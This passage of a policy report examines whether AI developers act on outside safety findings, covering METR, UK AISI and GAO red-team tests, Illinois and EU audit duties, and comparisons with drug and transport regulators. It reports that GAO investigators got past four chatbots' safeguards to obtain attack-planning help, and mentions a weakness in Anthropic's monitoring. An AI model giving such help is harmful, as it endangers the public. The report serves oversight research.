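| CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day | The tests led to security improvements; the companies' posts have the details |
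| METR's advice on the gpt-oss experiment | The advice changed the final experiment | OpenAI adopted eight of 17 recommendations |
| UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | OpenAI updated the safeguards several times | UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked |

OpenAI wrote that it had addressed the gaps the gpt-oss reviewers pointed out, but METR's own account does not fully support that claim. OpenAI did publish its reasons for rejecting some of the advice, which lets outsiders judge those decisions, although doing so does not count in a company's favor under the Belfer Center's definition.

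METR found a weakness in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and Anthropic quickly fixed it. A similar doubt remains, however, because there is less public evidence about whether Anthropic fixed the other weaknesses METR reported. A developer could remove this doubt by publishing how many weaknesses it had fixed and how many remained, without describing any of them.

These are changes to products, safeguards and experiments. It is harder to find a release that a developer says it stopped or postponed because of an outsider's finding. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, and cites experts' probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in biology, which became part of the overall assessment of each. OpenAI released both. The experts may have influenced the safeguards or the timing, but readers cannot tell what OpenAI would have done without the experts' work.

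A more recent case shows how hard it can be to link a finding to a fix. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators gave two of the platforms a mass-casualty scenario and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

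All four companies replied in writing. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, described improvements to their safeguards. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but the GAO did not independently verify this.

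OpenAI's replay is useful evidence that Astra handles those particular requests better. It does not show that GAO's work caused the improvement, since OpenAI may have trained Astra to refuse such requests anyway. The replay is also an easier test than GAO's, because the investigators could change their approach after a refusal, while a replay only repeats the old wording.

GAO did not say which platform gave which answers, and it withheld its prompts and methods so that others could not repeat the attacks. That was sensible, but it means that readers cannot match a company's fix to a weakness. During GAO's work, two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. To check whether its findings led to changes, GAO could attack the current versions for the same number of hours and publish only whether each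 one resisted.

The policy response so far has been a promise of hearings. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, said one of the committee's first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

### What laws and pledges require

Companies have been free to choose how they respond to most of these findings. Some must now let outsiders assess them, but that duty does not itself require them to respond.

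| Source of the duty | Who must act | By when | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers that signed it | When a model's risk assessment calls for outside evaluators | The European Commission can impose fines under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after first qualifying if that is later | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
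| White House accord | Its six signatories | No deadline | No penalty |

The EU code asks its signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", but only in some cases. The code sets out when an independent assessment is necessary (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Companies can decline to sign, but they must then show in some other way that they meet the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

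Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California's nor New York's law has an equivalent requirement. California's auditor registry applies to auditors and does not require developers to be audited.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities rules because the state does not decide which models are good or bad, and auditors check only whether a developer follows its own published framework. A company whose framework does not cover outside findings could therefore ignore one and still pass. Auditors also cannot hold a company to vague promises, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or clear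 authority to make decisions.

Other parts of the law may be more useful for following up findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that when developers deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If they materially change their framework, they have 30 days to publish the change and justify it. According to a fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft, they must also publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit within 30 days.

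The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that lied about having fixed a serious weakness might therefore face a penalty. The rule could also discourage companies from announcing fixes, because saying nothing would be safer.

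Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The largest fine for a first violation equals 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes subject to the audit, and a smaller share of revenue for the biggest companies. Federal rules could also replace the audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must list any federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent, and developers could comply with those instead.

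Employees may be the only people who know that their company ignored a finding. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's frontier law lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. In this respect, California gives employees more help than Illinois does.

Under the White House accord, companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported, but each company can decide for itself whether it has done so. OpenAI says its embedded assessments of November 2026 fulfil its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi finds this plausible but notes that Sam Altman promised more in September, when he said assessors would get employee-like access.

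Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

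Apollo's terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

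A US federal framework may also require developers to respond to failed tests, but outsiders cannot check because its rules are not public. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes this framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The government gave the group Protect Democracy 132 pages of records after a freedom of information request and a lawsuit, but Marcus says they reveal very little.

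### How older industries follow up

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

Drug manufacturing has rules of this kind. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration give a factory a written list of the problems they observed. If the problems are serious, the agency can send a public warning letter, which normally gives the company 15 working days to explain how it will correct them. Inspectors can return to check the corrections before the agency closes the case. If the company does not correct the problems, the agency can ask a court to order products seized or production stopped.

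The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is a closer comparison because, like METR and UK AISI, it cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the US transportation secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department in writing within 90 days, and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty for AI developers would still let them decide whether to repair a model, but the public would at least know their decision.

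The comparison with drugs fails partly because drug factory inspectors have detailed manufacturing rules to apply. AI assessors seldom have such rules, so a company can dispute whether a result is a defect. Anthropic, for example, questioned whether GAO's tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO saw value in comparing the two under controlled conditions, but replied that its work did not extend to measuring whether the chatbots were faster.

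A duty to repair every weakness would also be impossible to meet, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Developers would need to rank the weaknesses and say which ones they had left unrepaired. Even a 90-day deadline could be too long, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The developer should therefore say in its reply whether the newer model has the same weakness.

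*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that AI companies should try early versions of their risk practices and keep revising them, because research alone could take decades to produce mature ones. Karnofsky thinks it is too early for companies to imitate the finished procedures of mature industries. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list important open questions and eventually resolve them. His argument is a good reason not to fix detailed technical standards too soon, but it supports a duty to reply to findings, because nobody can tell whether a company is learning from its early attempts unless it records what it did about each problem.

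Mandatory audits can fail, as older industries also show. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. They prefer the example of Germany's steam-boiler inspectors. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. An insurer has a financial reason to check that a repair works, because it pays for the next explosion, whereas today's AI assessors have no such stake.

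*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would not require companies to publish sensitive repairs. A company would document its corrective actions and its reasons for them, and send this to the verifier and to the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system, with effort proportionate to the problem, and check that the repair had not made something related worse. The overseer would receive the full record, including confidential parts. A short public register would list each finding by number, with the date of the report, whether the company had replied, and whether its repair had passed the retest.
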